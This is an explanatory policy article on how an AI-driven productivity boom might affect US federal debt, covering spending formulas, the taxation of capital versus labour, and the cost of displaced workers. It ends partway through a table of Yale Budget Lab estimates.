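One quarter's growth is weak evidence of the trend. The 4.9% rate is what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace continued, and the agency's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, revised up from the 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

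Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. So far, the data show a recovery from a weak period, not an unprecedented boom.

It is also unclear how much of the recovery is due to AI. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits heavy investment in equipment and research, and workers who have stayed in their jobs long enough to get better at them. Some of that investment is in AI, but the gain from experienced staff would have happened without it. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

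Productivity growth is already close to the 2.5% in the survey's middle scenario, yet the economy is not growing fast enough to stabilise the debt. Hours worked rose by only 0.2% over the year, so output in the nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6%. For the economy to grow by 3.6% a year with so little growth in hours, productivity in that sector would have to grow by about 3.4% a year, and the rest of the economy would have to grow as fast as the sector does.

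### Why the timing matters

A boom that starts late has less time to enlarge the economy and more debt to offset. If spending rises half as fast as the extra GDP and interest rates match CBO's projections, growth of 3.1% a year from 2027 keeps debt at 101% of GDP in 2036. If the same boom starts in 2032, debt reaches about 111%. Getting it back to 101% by 2036 would require growth of about 4.7% a year from 2032 through 2036.

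Interest makes the delay expensive. The House Budget Committee calculates that 66 cents of every dollar the federal government borrows over the next ten years will go towards interest on its debt. The government then pays interest on that borrowing too.

Like electric motors, other technologies have taken decades to raise productivity. Wolfers notes that the personal computer took about twenty years to produce widespread gains and the Industrial Revolution about sixty.

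A boom can also reduce tax revenue at first, because companies deduct the cost of their AI investments, as Gaudette and Moller point out. That may already be happening. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, BLS reports, but corporate income tax revenue in October and November was 11% lower than a year earlier (Rainey 2026, *Deficit Hits $588 Billion in First Two Months of Fiscal Year*). Two months are too few to establish a trend, and the 2025 tax law also made deductions more generous.

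Total revenue fell by 2% over those two months, mostly because tariff revenue fell, while interest costs rose by 17%. The deficit was $130 billion larger than in the same months of 2025. Investors may not wait for growth to reverse this. Christian Keller, head of economics research at Barclays, told Reuters that if a recession came first, the AI boom "may not come quick enough before the market gets nervous".

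## Pensions, health care and other spending that rises with income

Dynan and colleagues expect an AI boom to lower the US debt ratio by 39 percentage points, 30 of them because spending would grow more slowly than GDP. Some of that lag follows from benefit formulas set in law, and the rest depends on assumptions about what Congress and health care providers will do.

### How the estimate works

Dynan and colleagues built four scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and estimated how each would affect the federal budget if Congress did not change its policies. The scenarios are illustrative, and they assign no probabilities to them. In the first, everyone's income rises by the same proportion. The others change who receives the extra income, and two of them also include job losses.

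The first scenario assumes that TFP in the nonfarm business sector grows 1.6% a year instead of the 1.1% CBO projects. That sector is about three quarters of the economy, so this directly adds 0.38 percentage points a year to GDP growth, which alone would make GDP about 12% larger after thirty years. With the extra investment that follows, GDP is 5% larger after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty.

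Auerbach and Gale estimated how changes in GDP would affect the budget by applying the percentage changes in CBO's 2025 study of alternative scenarios to its February 2026 baseline. For example, if the study showed that faster growth cuts Social Security's share of GDP by 6% after twenty years, they would cut the baseline share for 2046 by 6%. Their estimate therefore relies on CBO's assumptions, apart from a change to discretionary spending. CBO's own results are similar. The same productivity gain lowers the debt ratio by 43 points in the 2025 study, as Auerbach and Gale report, and by 44 points in CBO's 2023 edition.

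### Why an argument about revenue depends on spending

Only 2 of the 39 points come from revenue, even though the usual argument is that AI will bring in much more tax. Revenue's share is small because all 39 points are measured relative to GDP.

Suppose a country has GDP of $1,000 billion, collects $180 billion in revenue and spends $200 billion on programmes. AI then raises GDP by 16%, and revenue also rises 16%, to $209 billion. If spending stays at $200 billion, the primary deficit of $20 billion becomes a surplus of $9 billion. In dollars, the whole improvement comes from extra tax revenue, but as a share of GDP, revenue is still 18%, while spending has fallen from 20% to about 17%. If spending also rises by 16%, to $232 billion, the primary deficit remains 2% of GDP.

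AI-driven growth would raise tax revenue, as the optimists say, but this lowers the debt ratio only if the government doesn't raise spending in proportion. The 30 points equal an average saving of about 1% of GDP a year over thirty years, far more than the gain from bracket creep. A forecast of AI tax revenue is therefore of little use for judging the debt without a forecast of spending.

### Social Security and two retirees

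Social Security sets a pension when a worker becomes eligible at 62 and then adjusts it every year. To set it, the agency scales up the worker's past earnings by the growth in average wages since then and averages the highest 35 years, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. In 2026 the full pension is 90% of the first $1,286 of those average monthly earnings, 32% of the next part up to $7,749, and 15% of the rest. The two thresholds also rise with average wages, so if all wages double, new pensions double.

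Once a retiree starts receiving a pension, it rises with consumer prices rather than wages, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026).

The Social Security Administration's *Benefit Calculation Examples for Workers Retiring in 2026* include a worker with average earnings of $5,825 a month and a full pension of about $2,610. Suppose Maria is that worker. Ben is ten years younger, earns the same as she did relative to the average wage, and becomes eligible in 2036. The table shows both pensions in 2036, in 2026 prices, and ignores a short lag in the wage adjustment.

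| Monthly amount in 2036 | Wages grow 1% a year faster than prices | Wages grow 2% a year faster than prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's average earnings | $6,434 | $7,101 |
| Ben's pension | $2,883 | $3,181 |
| Maria's pension | $2,610 | $2,610 |

The faster wage growth adds about $300 a month to Ben's pension and nothing to Maria's. In the right-hand column, wages are 22% higher than in 2026, but the two pensions together cost only 11% more than two such pensions did then. The workers who fund them pay tax on the full 22% increase.

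Faster wage growth lowers Social Security's share of GDP permanently only if it continues. Each year, new retirees like Ben, whose pensions already reflect the higher wages, replace older ones like Maria. If wage growth returned to its old rate, the share would gradually rise back over the following decades as people who retired before or during the boom died.

### Health care

Medicare has no formula that ties its total cost to wages or prices. In the long run, CBO assumes that spending per patient grows at the same rate as GDP per person, plus "additional cost growth". If GDP per person grows by 1.5% a year and additional cost growth is 0.5 percentage points, spending per patient grows by 2%. If AI raises growth in GDP per person to 2%, spending per patient grows by 2.5%. Under this assumption, spending per patient would grow faster than GDP per person with or without AI.

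Almost all of the estimated health saving comes from the first decade, when CBO's growth scenarios leave Medicare spending unchanged. GDP is 5% larger by the end of that decade, so Medicare spending as a share of GDP is about 5% below the baseline and stays that far below it afterwards. This would lower total spending on the major health programmes in 2056 from 8.1% of GDP to roughly 7.7%, still far above today's 6.0%.

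CBO treats Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program in much the same way. Spending on them lags slightly further behind GDP than Medicare spending does, because faster growth lifts some families above the income limits. That lowers public spending, but a family that loses Medicaid after a pay rise may not feel better off.

Higher health costs also create pressure for more public money. Patients pay part of the cost of doctors' services through Medicare premiums, which rise when spending does. Dynan and colleagues note that governments have tended to increase subsidies when health insurance has become more expensive. This is another reason to doubt the ten-year pause in Medicare spending.

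### Everything else

Any projection of discretionary spending depends on a guess about future political decisions. Dynan and colleagues thought it implausible that faster growth would have no effect on the dollar amount for thirty years, as CBO's growth scenarios assume. They assumed instead that spending would rise with inflation for ten years and then, after a five-year transition, with GDP. With the AI boom, discretionary spending falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056, compared with 4.0% under CBO's approach. AI causes little of that fall, since the baseline already has discretionary spending at 4.8% of GDP in 2036.

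CBO assumes that growth does not change spending on food assistance, veterans' benefits and other smaller programmes. This is probably a little pessimistic for programmes with income limits, since fewer people would qualify for them in a richer country.

Applying these rules to CBO's baseline gives a rough split of the 30 points:

| Programmes | Points off the debt ratio by 2056 | Main reason for the lag |
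|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 8 | The law ties existing pensions to prices |
| Medicare, Medicaid and other major health programmes | 10 | CBO holds most of the spending unchanged for ten years |
| All other programmes | 12 | CBO's assumptions about Congress and smaller benefits |

Only about a quarter of the saving, then, comes from an explicit rule that would operate without further decision. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner make a similar distinction in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a summary of their paper. They attribute the lag in Social Security to the law, and the lag in other benefit programmes largely to CBO's projection methods.

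If the Social Security rule stayed in place but spending on all other programmes kept pace with the larger economy, debt would reach about 158% of GDP in 2056. That is about 17 percentage points below the baseline of 175%, which is less than half of the improvement in the headline estimate.

### Why the improvement may be "partly illusory"

Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement they find may prove "at least partly illusory", because Congress has not usually let the relevant parts of the budget shrink relative to GDP. Nondefence discretionary spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for six decades, and neither have benefit programmes other than Social Security and the major health programmes. Defence spending has shown no trend for three decades. Revenue has also been steady, averaging 17.3% of GDP over the past fifty years, according to CBO.

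No law keeps these shares constant. *The Federal Government's Discretionary Spending* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Gullo, 2026) attributes the stability of discretionary spending to underlying factors rather than explicit targets. The government has to match private pay, and demand for roads, research and air traffic control grows with the population and economy.

If Congress responded to an AI boom by keeping revenue and the "all other programmes" group at their shares of GDP in CBO's baseline, about 14 of the 39 points would disappear, and debt would reach roughly 150% of GDP in 2056. If health spending also kept pace with GDP during the first decade, debt would reach about 160%.

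Even this may be too optimistic, because the baseline shares fall below what Congress has historically spent. Holding discretionary spending at its 2026 share of GDP would cost 1.1% of GDP a year more than the baseline by 2036, about as much as the average annual saving from AI growth across all programmes. That would leave little of the saving for the debt.

CBO tested a more drastic version in 2023. It held discretionary spending at its thirty-year average of 7.1% of GDP and revenue at its average of 17.2%. Together, these assumptions worsened the budget balance by 2.6% of GDP a year compared with the baseline, and debt would exceed 250% of GDP by 2053. The scenario is too pessimistic as a forecast because discretionary spending is now well below that average. But it shows how much the official outlook, even before accounting for AI, depends on Congress spending a smaller share of GDP on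 discretionary programs and collecting a larger share in revenue than it has in the past.

### Whether a richer country should let government shrink

One reply is that a richer country needn't follow past spending patterns. If a pension or food benefit is meant to guarantee a minimum standard of living, it doesn't need to rise with everyone else's income. Maria can buy as much in 2036 as she could in 2026, and if she owns shares, an AI boom may also have made her wealthier. The government can save money without cutting the real value of any benefit already being paid, and if it does the same work for a smaller share of national income, it might simply be well run.

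The opposing view is that people judge a pension or a public service by the standards of their own time. Maria's pension starts at 45% of the average monthly earnings of a worker like her. After 25 years it would be 35% of such a worker's earnings if wages grew 1% a year faster than prices, and 27% if they grew 2% faster. Some retirees own no shares that could make up the difference. Dynan and colleagues ask whether most people would see this decline as the intended design of Social Security or as a breach of the contract between generations.

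Whether discretionary spending has to rise with income depends partly on practical need. A country does not need a larger army just because it grows richer, although it may need one if its rivals do. A road network probably has to grow with traffic.

Which view is right depends on what people want from government, which growth figures do not measure. Dynan and colleagues offer some evidence of what voters accept. They point out that Americans' median personal income, after inflation, is more than 50% higher than half a century ago, yet public support for higher taxes or lower benefits is still quite limited.

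Social Security is the exception. Congress has tied pensions in payment to prices since 1975, through periods of both fast and slow wage growth. A saving that builds gradually under an old rule is easier to sustain than one that requires Congress to refuse higher budgets every year. The 8 points from Social Security are therefore more credible than the 12 from other programmes, although a boom that opened a much wider gap between Maria and Ben would put the rule under more pressure than it has ever faced.

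### Is spending growth the root of the problem?

Boccia (2026), in *An AI Tax Boom Could Curtail America's Debt. But Not Solve It*, blames the worsening budget mainly on the growth of health care and Social Security spending rather than a shortage of revenue. Boccia, who directs budget policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to slow that growth instead of looking for ways to tax the gains from AI. She adds that AI could make the problem worse, because higher productivity soon raises new retirees' pensions and new drugs and treatments add to Medicare's costs.

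The long-run figures support much of the diagnosis, since only Social Security, health care and interest grow relative to GDP in CBO's baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending in 10 Graphs* (2024) also attributes past increases in federal spending relative to GDP largely to benefit programmes.

Health care accounts for much more of the projected rise in spending than Social Security does. The Center for Retirement Research's *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026) notes that Social Security's costs roughly stabilise relative to GDP. In CBO's baseline, they rise by only 0.1% of GDP between 2036 and 2056.

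Boccia's claim that productivity growth would make matters worse is weaker for Social Security, because existing pensions do not rise with wages. As long as wages keep up with GDP, Social Security becomes cheaper relative to the economy, which is why it contributes 8 points to the improvement. AI could still raise its cost by helping people live longer, but that effect is separate from productivity growth. She may be right about health care. If AI produces many expensive treatments that patients want, the "additional cost growth" in CBO's formula would rise, and a larger economy would not automatically offset it.

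Lower revenue also contributes to the gap. CBO's projection of debt in 2055 rose from 156% of GDP in its 2025 outlook to 172% in its 2026 outlook, and Auerbach and Gale attribute this largely to the 2025 tax and spending law, which reduced revenue. CRFB reports that interest costs are projected to grow by 3.7% of GDP between 2025 and 2056, more than the growth in Social Security and health care spending combined. That interest is owed on debt from both past and future deficits, whether tax cuts or spending caused them.

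Jessica Riedl, a budget analyst at the Brookings Institution, shares Boccia's concern about benefit spending but disagrees with her about taxes. She argues in Reason that closing the deficit would take both Social Security and Medicare reforms and new broad-based taxes. She calculates that an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would bring in $834 billion in 2036, or 1.8% of GDP. This is about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit she expects under current policies and a quarter of the smaller deficit in CBO's baseline.

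Riedl means this as a warning against optimism, but she makes favourable assumptions about spending. She counts all the extra tax revenue, assumes that AI's effects on Social Security and health costs roughly balance out, and does not allow for Congress raising other budgets as the economy grows. Because programmes cost more than the government collects, letting all of them grow in line with GDP would use up the entire $834 billion.

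Riedl is also sceptical that AI will make government much cheaper to run. The nondefence federal workforce stopped growing but did not shrink as computers and the internet spread in the 1980s and 1990s. Cutting a tenth of today's 2.2 million civilian jobs would save about $30 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of GDP. Administration accounts for a quarter of national health care spending, so the possible savings there are far larger, but she points out that providers and insurers have kept many past efficiency gains for themselves. Better diagnosis can also lead doctors to find and treat conditions that would never have caused harm.

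Decisions about benefits can affect public debt as much as faster productivity growth does. In its 2023 study, CBO found that limiting Social Security benefits to what the programme's own funds could pay would leave debt at 132% of GDP in 2053, instead of 181%. An extra half point of productivity growth would leave it at 137%.

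## Income that moves from wages to capital

Revenue keeps pace with GDP only if the government taxes the extra income from AI about as heavily as it taxes income today. The United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from assets. If most of the gains go to the owners of companies, software and data centres, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy.

A larger capital share and more concentrated ownership affect tax revenue differently, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a bakery earns $100 and pays $60 to its staff and $40 to its ten shareholders. If new software raises the profit to $50 while pay stays the same, the capital share rises from 40% to about 45%, whoever owns the shares. If one shareholder instead buys out the other nine, the capital share stays at 40%, but one person receives all the profit.

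When capital's share of income grows, the average tax rate tends to fall because capital income is taxed more lightly than wages. More concentrated ownership of capital tends to raise the average rate because richer people pay higher rates, although the very richest can postpone or avoid much of the tax on their gains.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that the wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of American wealth and the bottom half about 2%, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A larger capital share would therefore mostly benefit people near the top, so ownership would probably shift along with income shares.

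### One formula with two tax rates

A simple formula shows how the split between wages and capital affects revenue:

*revenue / GDP = labour tax rate × labour share + capital tax rate × capital share*

Suppose a country has GDP of $100 billion and a labour share of 60%, and its government taxes labour income at an effective rate of 28% and capital income at 15%. AI then raises GDP by $10 billion. The table compares what happens if owners of capital receive the whole gain with what happens if workers and owners split it according to their existing shares of income.

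| $ billion | Before AI | Capital gets all the gain | Workers and owners share the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Capital income | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Revenue | 22.8 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 22.8% | 22.1% | 22.8% |

When capital gets all the gain, the government collects $1.5 billion more, but its revenue falls as a share of GDP. That share falls whenever the extra income is taxed at less than the existing average rate, which is 22.8% here.

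When income shifts towards capital, whether the budget improves depends on spending. If the government keeps programme spending at $25 billion after the boom, its primary deficit shrinks from $2.2 billion to $0.7 billion. If spending grows in line with GDP, to $27.5 billion, the primary deficit widens to $3.2 billion, or 2.9% of GDP.

### Why the United States taxes capital more lightly

The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% for corporate profits and 23.8% for long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. These rates exaggerate the difference because the same profit can be taxed twice, first as corporate income and then as a capital gain. Suppose a company earns $100, pays $21 in corporate tax and keeps the rest, which raises the value of its shares by $79. If the shareholder sells and pays 23.8% of that gain,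 the government collects about $40 in total. A wealthy shareholder's profit can therefore be taxed slightly more than a high earner's salary, but much capital income escapes at least one of the two taxes.

Companies can deduct the full cost of many investments immediately, which economists call expensing. The 2025 tax law restored full expensing for equipment and research and introduced it for factories (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Suppose a company pays $100 for a machine that brings in $110 a year later, and its owners could have earned the same 10% elsewhere. At a 21% tax rate, the deduction saves $21, so the machine costs the owners $79. A year later, the company pays $23.10 in tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is 10% more than $79. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the proceeds, so the corporate tax does not reduce the owners' return.

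If the machine brings in $200 instead, the government receives $42 in return for its $21, compared with $23.10 from an ordinary investment. With expensing, the corporate tax therefore falls mainly on exceptional profits. How much corporate tax AI generates will depend heavily on how much of its income is exceptional, which nobody knows.

AI also relies heavily on assets that the tax system favours. Effective tax rates on new investment are lowest for intangible assets, such as the results of research, and next lowest for equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

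Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, argue that expensing favours machines over people. They compare a $500,000 machine, perhaps bought with a ten-year loan, with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. The company deducts the machine's full cost at once but deducts the wages year by year. With a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, the earlier deduction is worth about $20,000. But this advantage comes from the loan, because a company that pays cash for the machine deducts the cost when it pays, as it does with wages.

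Shareholders benefit from delay too, because they owe tax on a capital gain only when they sell. Suppose shares grow by 8% a year for thirty years. An investor who paid 23.8% of the gain every year would earn 6.1% a year after tax. An investor who paid once at the end would earn 7.1% a year, so the effective rate is about 11%. If the investor dies without selling, the heirs can treat the shares' value at death as the purchase price. Under this rule, known as step-up in basis, nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain.

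Many shareholders do not pay tax on gains even when they sell. Rosenthal and Mucciolo report in *Who's Left to Tax?* that taxable accounts held 27% of US shares in 2022, down from 79% in 1965. Retirement accounts, other tax-exempt bodies and foreign investors now hold most of the rest. The government still collects corporate tax on the companies' profits, and many retired people pay income tax on what they withdraw from retirement accounts.

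### An estimate for 2030

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimated in July 2026 how a shift towards capital would affect revenue. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year, the labour share falls, and federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3%) higher than CBO projects, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. In a slow-growth scenario, revenue hardly changes.

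If the faster growth starts in 2027, GDP in 2030 would be about 6% larger than CBO projects. Revenue would rise by only about half that percentage, so revenue as a share of GDP would fall by almost half a percentage point. The Treasury would collect roughly 10 cents of each extra dollar of GDP, compared with about 18 cents of the average dollar today. If the shares of income going to wages and capital stayed fixed, revenue would grow about as fast as GDP, which supports CBO's view that bracket creep adds little.

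CBO projects a deficit of $2.2 trillion for 2030, about ten times the extra revenue. Axios uses this comparison to show how little growth would help. The comparison is harsh because it leaves out any saving from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and it allows only a few years for the boom to enlarge the economy. Still, even if the labour share did not fall, the extra revenue would cover only about a fifth of the deficit, so the falling share is not the main obstacle by 2030.

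Iselin and Nunn also found that revenue rises if AI widens the gap between high and low earners, because high earners pay higher tax rates, and falls if AI narrows it.

### When the richest fifth receive all the gains

In the second scenario in Dynan and colleagues, the richest fifth of households receive all the gains from an extra half point of TFP growth a year. The extra growth lowers the 2056 debt ratio by 49 points, compared with 39 if everyone shares the gains. The labour share does not change, but the government taxes the extra income at the richest fifth's average rate of 25.9%. The estimate assumes, without detailed modelling, that the saving on Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program is a third smaller than with shared gains, because fewer families' incomes rise enough for them to leave those programmes.

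These extra 10 points would be hard to keep. Most households would see no income gain from an economy that had grown by 16%, and many would want the government to do more for them. Dynan and colleagues mention wider health insurance subsidies, housing assistance, pre-school places and care for older people as possible responses. Congress has also passed tax cuts that increased inequality, in 2017 and 2025, and another tax cut for high earners would reduce the revenue that this scenario relies on.

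### When capital receives all the gains

In the paper's most disruptive scenario, AI adds a full percentage point a year to TFP growth, and GDP is 35% larger after thirty years. The unemployment rate rises by 2 points and labour force participation falls by 4 points. Capital owners in the richest fifth receive all the extra income, and people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI.

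Debt again falls by 49 points, although the extra growth is twice as large. If the government taxed the gains at 25.9%, debt would fall by 94 points, to about 81% of GDP, well below today's level. The 45-point difference comes entirely from the assumption that capital is taxed at 15%. The table shows how Dynan and colleagues arrived at that rate.

| Type of capital income | Tax rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary return on new equipment | 6% |
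| Ordinary return on new business buildings | 21% |
| Ordinary return on all new investment, roughly weighted | 10% |
| Existing assets and exceptional profits | 28% |
| Half ordinary returns, half existing assets and exceptional profits | 19% |
| The same mix after an allowance for tax evasion | 15% |

The rates for equipment and buildings come from CBO and apply to investments that earn just enough to be worthwhile. The 28% combines two taxes. A company pays 21% of its profit and the owner then pays an effective 9% of what is left, so the owner keeps 79% × 91%, or 72%. The 9% is a third of the richest fifth's average tax rate, a rough allowance for deferral and step-up.

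In their summary of the paper, Dynan and colleagues say the capital rate is more than 40% below the rate on income generally. That figure compares the 15% capital rate with the 25.9% that the richest fifth pay. The capital rate is only about 27% below the 20.6% average for all households.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed capital tax rate. Assuming a rate of 25.9% instead of 15% lowers debt by another 45 points, or about 4 points for each percentage point of tax. The least certain assumption is the even split between ordinary returns and more heavily taxed income. The next table varies that split and keeps the same proportional allowance for evasion. The results are approximate.

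| Share of AI income from existing assets and exceptional profits | Capital tax rate | Reduction in the 2056 debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 20 points |
| 25% | 11% | 34 points |
| 50% | 15% | 49 points |
| 75% | 19% | 64 points |
| 100% | 22% | 78 points |

If a few AI companies earn enormous profits, the government might do much better than Dynan and colleagues assume. AI could plausibly also help tax authorities find people who cheat, and eliminating evasion altogether would lower debt by about another 16 points.

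The estimate also makes no allowance in its 9% rate for shares in tax-exempt accounts, so it is too optimistic. If only 27% of shares were subject to that tax, as Rosenthal and Mucciolo's figures suggest, the improvement would shrink from 49 points to about 41. This adjustment probably overstates the problem, since retired people pay tax on many of their withdrawals from these accounts.

Dynan and colleagues also leave out the tax lost when machines replace workers and wages turn into profits. They argue that the loss might be small if most of the displaced workers are low-paid, because they pay little federal income tax. It would be larger if AI replaced lawyers and programmers.

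The more serious weakness is the assumption that spending would not keep pace with GDP. In the scenario with half a point of extra growth and shared gains, slower spending accounts for 30 points of the 39-point improvement. With twice the extra growth, it would account for about 60 points, more than the whole 49-point improvement. If spending kept pace with GDP, debt would end up near or above the baseline's 175% of GDP, even though the economy would be 35% larger.

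For any given growth rate, debt falls less when the income goes to lightly taxed capital. In the capital-only scenario, debt falls no further than when high-earning workers share the gains, even with twice as much extra growth. Gordon and Patel are therefore misleading when they write, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, that debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to those at the top. But they are right that how capital is taxed makes a large difference.

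### Will the labour share keep falling?

In its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, BLS put the labour share at 53.0% of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Barr said the decline has been particularly steep over the past year. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline, but not all of it.

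AI does not seem to be the main cause of the fall in the labour share so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Roytburg attributes those gains to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Daco sees no reason why the labour share should stop falling at 50%.

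The long decline in labor's share of income has not visibly reduced federal revenue. With the tax rates in the worked example, a fall in that share from above 60% to 53% in a sector that produces three-quarters of GDP would reduce revenue by roughly 1% of GDP a year. Yet revenue is 17.5% of GDP, slightly above its fifty-year average. Tariffs, bracket creep and fast-growing top incomes probably helped make up the difference. A gradual shift towards capital can therefore be manageable, but a rapid one would leave less time for other revenue to grow.

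The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, considers the concern overstated. It expects most displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before the government collected less money than it does now. The paper starts from a share of 57%, which seems to come from a broader measure than the BLS one. The share would have to drop to about 52% in a single year for revenue to fall below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. For revenue to stay below that level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%.

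ITIF makes a good case that tax revenue will not collapse. But it measures revenue in dollars, and the cost of pensions, health care and interest also grows. If revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years while GDP grew by 4% a year, it would shrink by about a third as a share of GDP. Much smaller falls in the labour share would also matter. At ITIF's assumed 17% tax rate on labour income, a fall of five percentage points would cost about 0.85% of GDP. The true loss would be smaller, because ITIF's model leaves out the tax on the capital income that replaces the wages.

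Another reply is that the labour share looks steadier when measured against net rather than gross income. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, write that workers' and owners' shares of net national income have stayed roughly stable over the past century. Net income leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out assets. For example, computers become obsolete quickly, so part of a company's gross income only pays for new ones. The net measure is often more relevant for tax purposes because companies can deduct that cost.

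The future labour share depends partly on competition between AI companies. Reuters reports that Barr described two possibilities: AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", with widely shared gains, or a few companies and their investors could take most of the income. In the 1990s, a handful of technology companies gained first, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. Roytburg cautions that AI may not follow the same timetable.

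Competition would probably help both workers and the budget, because more of the gains would reach wages. If competition fails, the budget might suffer less than workers, because a monopoly's exceptional profits are taxed at a higher rate than ordinary returns.

A company might also delay paying tax. If it puts nearly all its surplus into new data centres, it can deduct much of the cost at once and report little taxable profit. Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes an extreme version, in which AI systems run AI companies and reinvest most of what they earn. Many of the gains from AI are still in share prices. Bunn and Muresianu note that these gains are not yet taxable profits, although investors who sell may owe capital gains tax. But some local governments have already benefited. Loudoun County in Virginia was able to lower taxes on residents in 2025 partly because it collects so much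 property tax from data centres.

### Raising taxes on capital

Congress could respond to a falling labour share by taxing capital more. In the worked example, where capital receives all the gains, raising the capital tax rate from 15% to 16.6% would keep revenue at 22.8% of GDP. This increase is modest, but it is still a tax increase, so relying on it is consistent only with the narrower claim that growth makes higher taxes on *work* unnecessary.

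Some options need no new kind of tax. Dynan and colleagues cite Zachary Liscow, who wants to restore the top income tax rate to its level before 2017, return the corporate rate to its historical level and end step-up at death, which lets gains made before the owner's death escape income tax. He calculates that existing taxes reach about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%, including gains on assets they have not sold. Raising the capital gains tax alone would give investors another reason to hold their shares until they die, so it would raise more money if Congress also ended step-up.

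Other proposals go further. Wamhoff and colleagues explain that Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on tradable shares every year, even if the owner has not sold the shares. A proposed California tax would take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. Its supporters cite research by Boll, Saez and Zucman, which found that these billionaires paid only 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 through 2025. A federal wealth tax might be unconstitutional. Some economists would rather tax consumption or give the public shares in companies.

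Dynan and colleagues expect higher taxes on capital to reduce saving, investment and growth, though they do not estimate by how much. Capital can also move abroad, so a country that raises these taxes alone would collect less and lose more investment than one that acts with others. ITIF says that companies pay for much of their research from profits. US semiconductor companies spend about 17.7% of their revenue on research and development, and ITIF fears that higher taxes would help China catch up.

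How much investment the country loses depends on the type of tax. If Congress raised the corporate rate to 30% but kept expensing, the company in the earlier example would save $30 when it bought its $100 machine and pay $33 a year later. It would still earn 10%. Repealing expensing, which Wamhoff and colleagues list as an option, would raise the tax on every new machine, including those barely worth buying. A higher corporate rate with expensing is therefore less harmful to ordinary investment. It could still drive the most profitable companies abroad, because they would pay more tax on their exceptional profits.

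A higher tax rate on capital could raise more revenue even if it slowed growth. In the worked example, the higher rate would have to eliminate nearly half of the $10 billion gain from AI before the government collected less than it would at 15%. Households would be poorer long before that point, so a tax can raise revenue and still not be worthwhile.

A special tax on AI would raise money less reliably. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on the computing power used to train AI models would discourage training and raise less as training became more efficient. A tax on each use of a model would fall on productive and wasteful uses alike. If such taxes slowed AI adoption, they would also reduce the growth the government hopes to tax. Gordon and Patel favour taxing capital income in general more effectively. They note that a tax on windfall profits would in principle not discourage investment,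 but that windfalls are hard to tax and the revenue could be years away.

Bunn and Muresianu oppose redesigning the tax system around speculation about future jobs. They want low rates, broad tax bases and no special penalties on investment, and would use any unexpected revenue prudently. Waiting would also let Congress see whether the labour share falls further. Dynan and colleagues warn that delay could make action harder, because the people who gain most from AI would also gain political influence. They suggest Congress could pass some measures now that would take effect only if the capital share rises above a set level.

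## The cost of supporting displaced workers

When a worker loses a job to AI, the government collects less tax and usually pays more in benefits. Someone who earned $60,000 and paid a fifth of it in federal tax no longer pays that $12,000 and may claim several thousand dollars in unemployment benefits. If the former employer's profit rises as a result, the government recovers part of the loss by taxing that profit, usually at a lower rate.

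These costs can arrive before AI has enlarged the economy much. A company can lay people off as soon as software can do their work, whereas new businesses take longer to appear and start paying tax. Until then, the government has to borrow to support displaced workers without raising taxes. Suppose it borrows $50 billion at the end of each year for five years, at 5% interest. It then owes $276 billion, including $26 billion of interest. If growth then brings in an extra $50 billion a year and nobody needs support any longer, the government finishes repaying the debt in the seventh year.

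### Yale's estimates for 2035

In May 2026, the Yale Budget Lab used a simple model of the US economy to estimate how job losses would change the effect of an AI boom on federal debt. In the best case, productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years and displaced workers move smoothly into new jobs. In two other cases, some displaced workers leave the labour force and the government supports them. The table shows the results, as reported in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

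| Case | Yearly support per displaced worker | Debt in 2035, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No AI surge | – | 118 |
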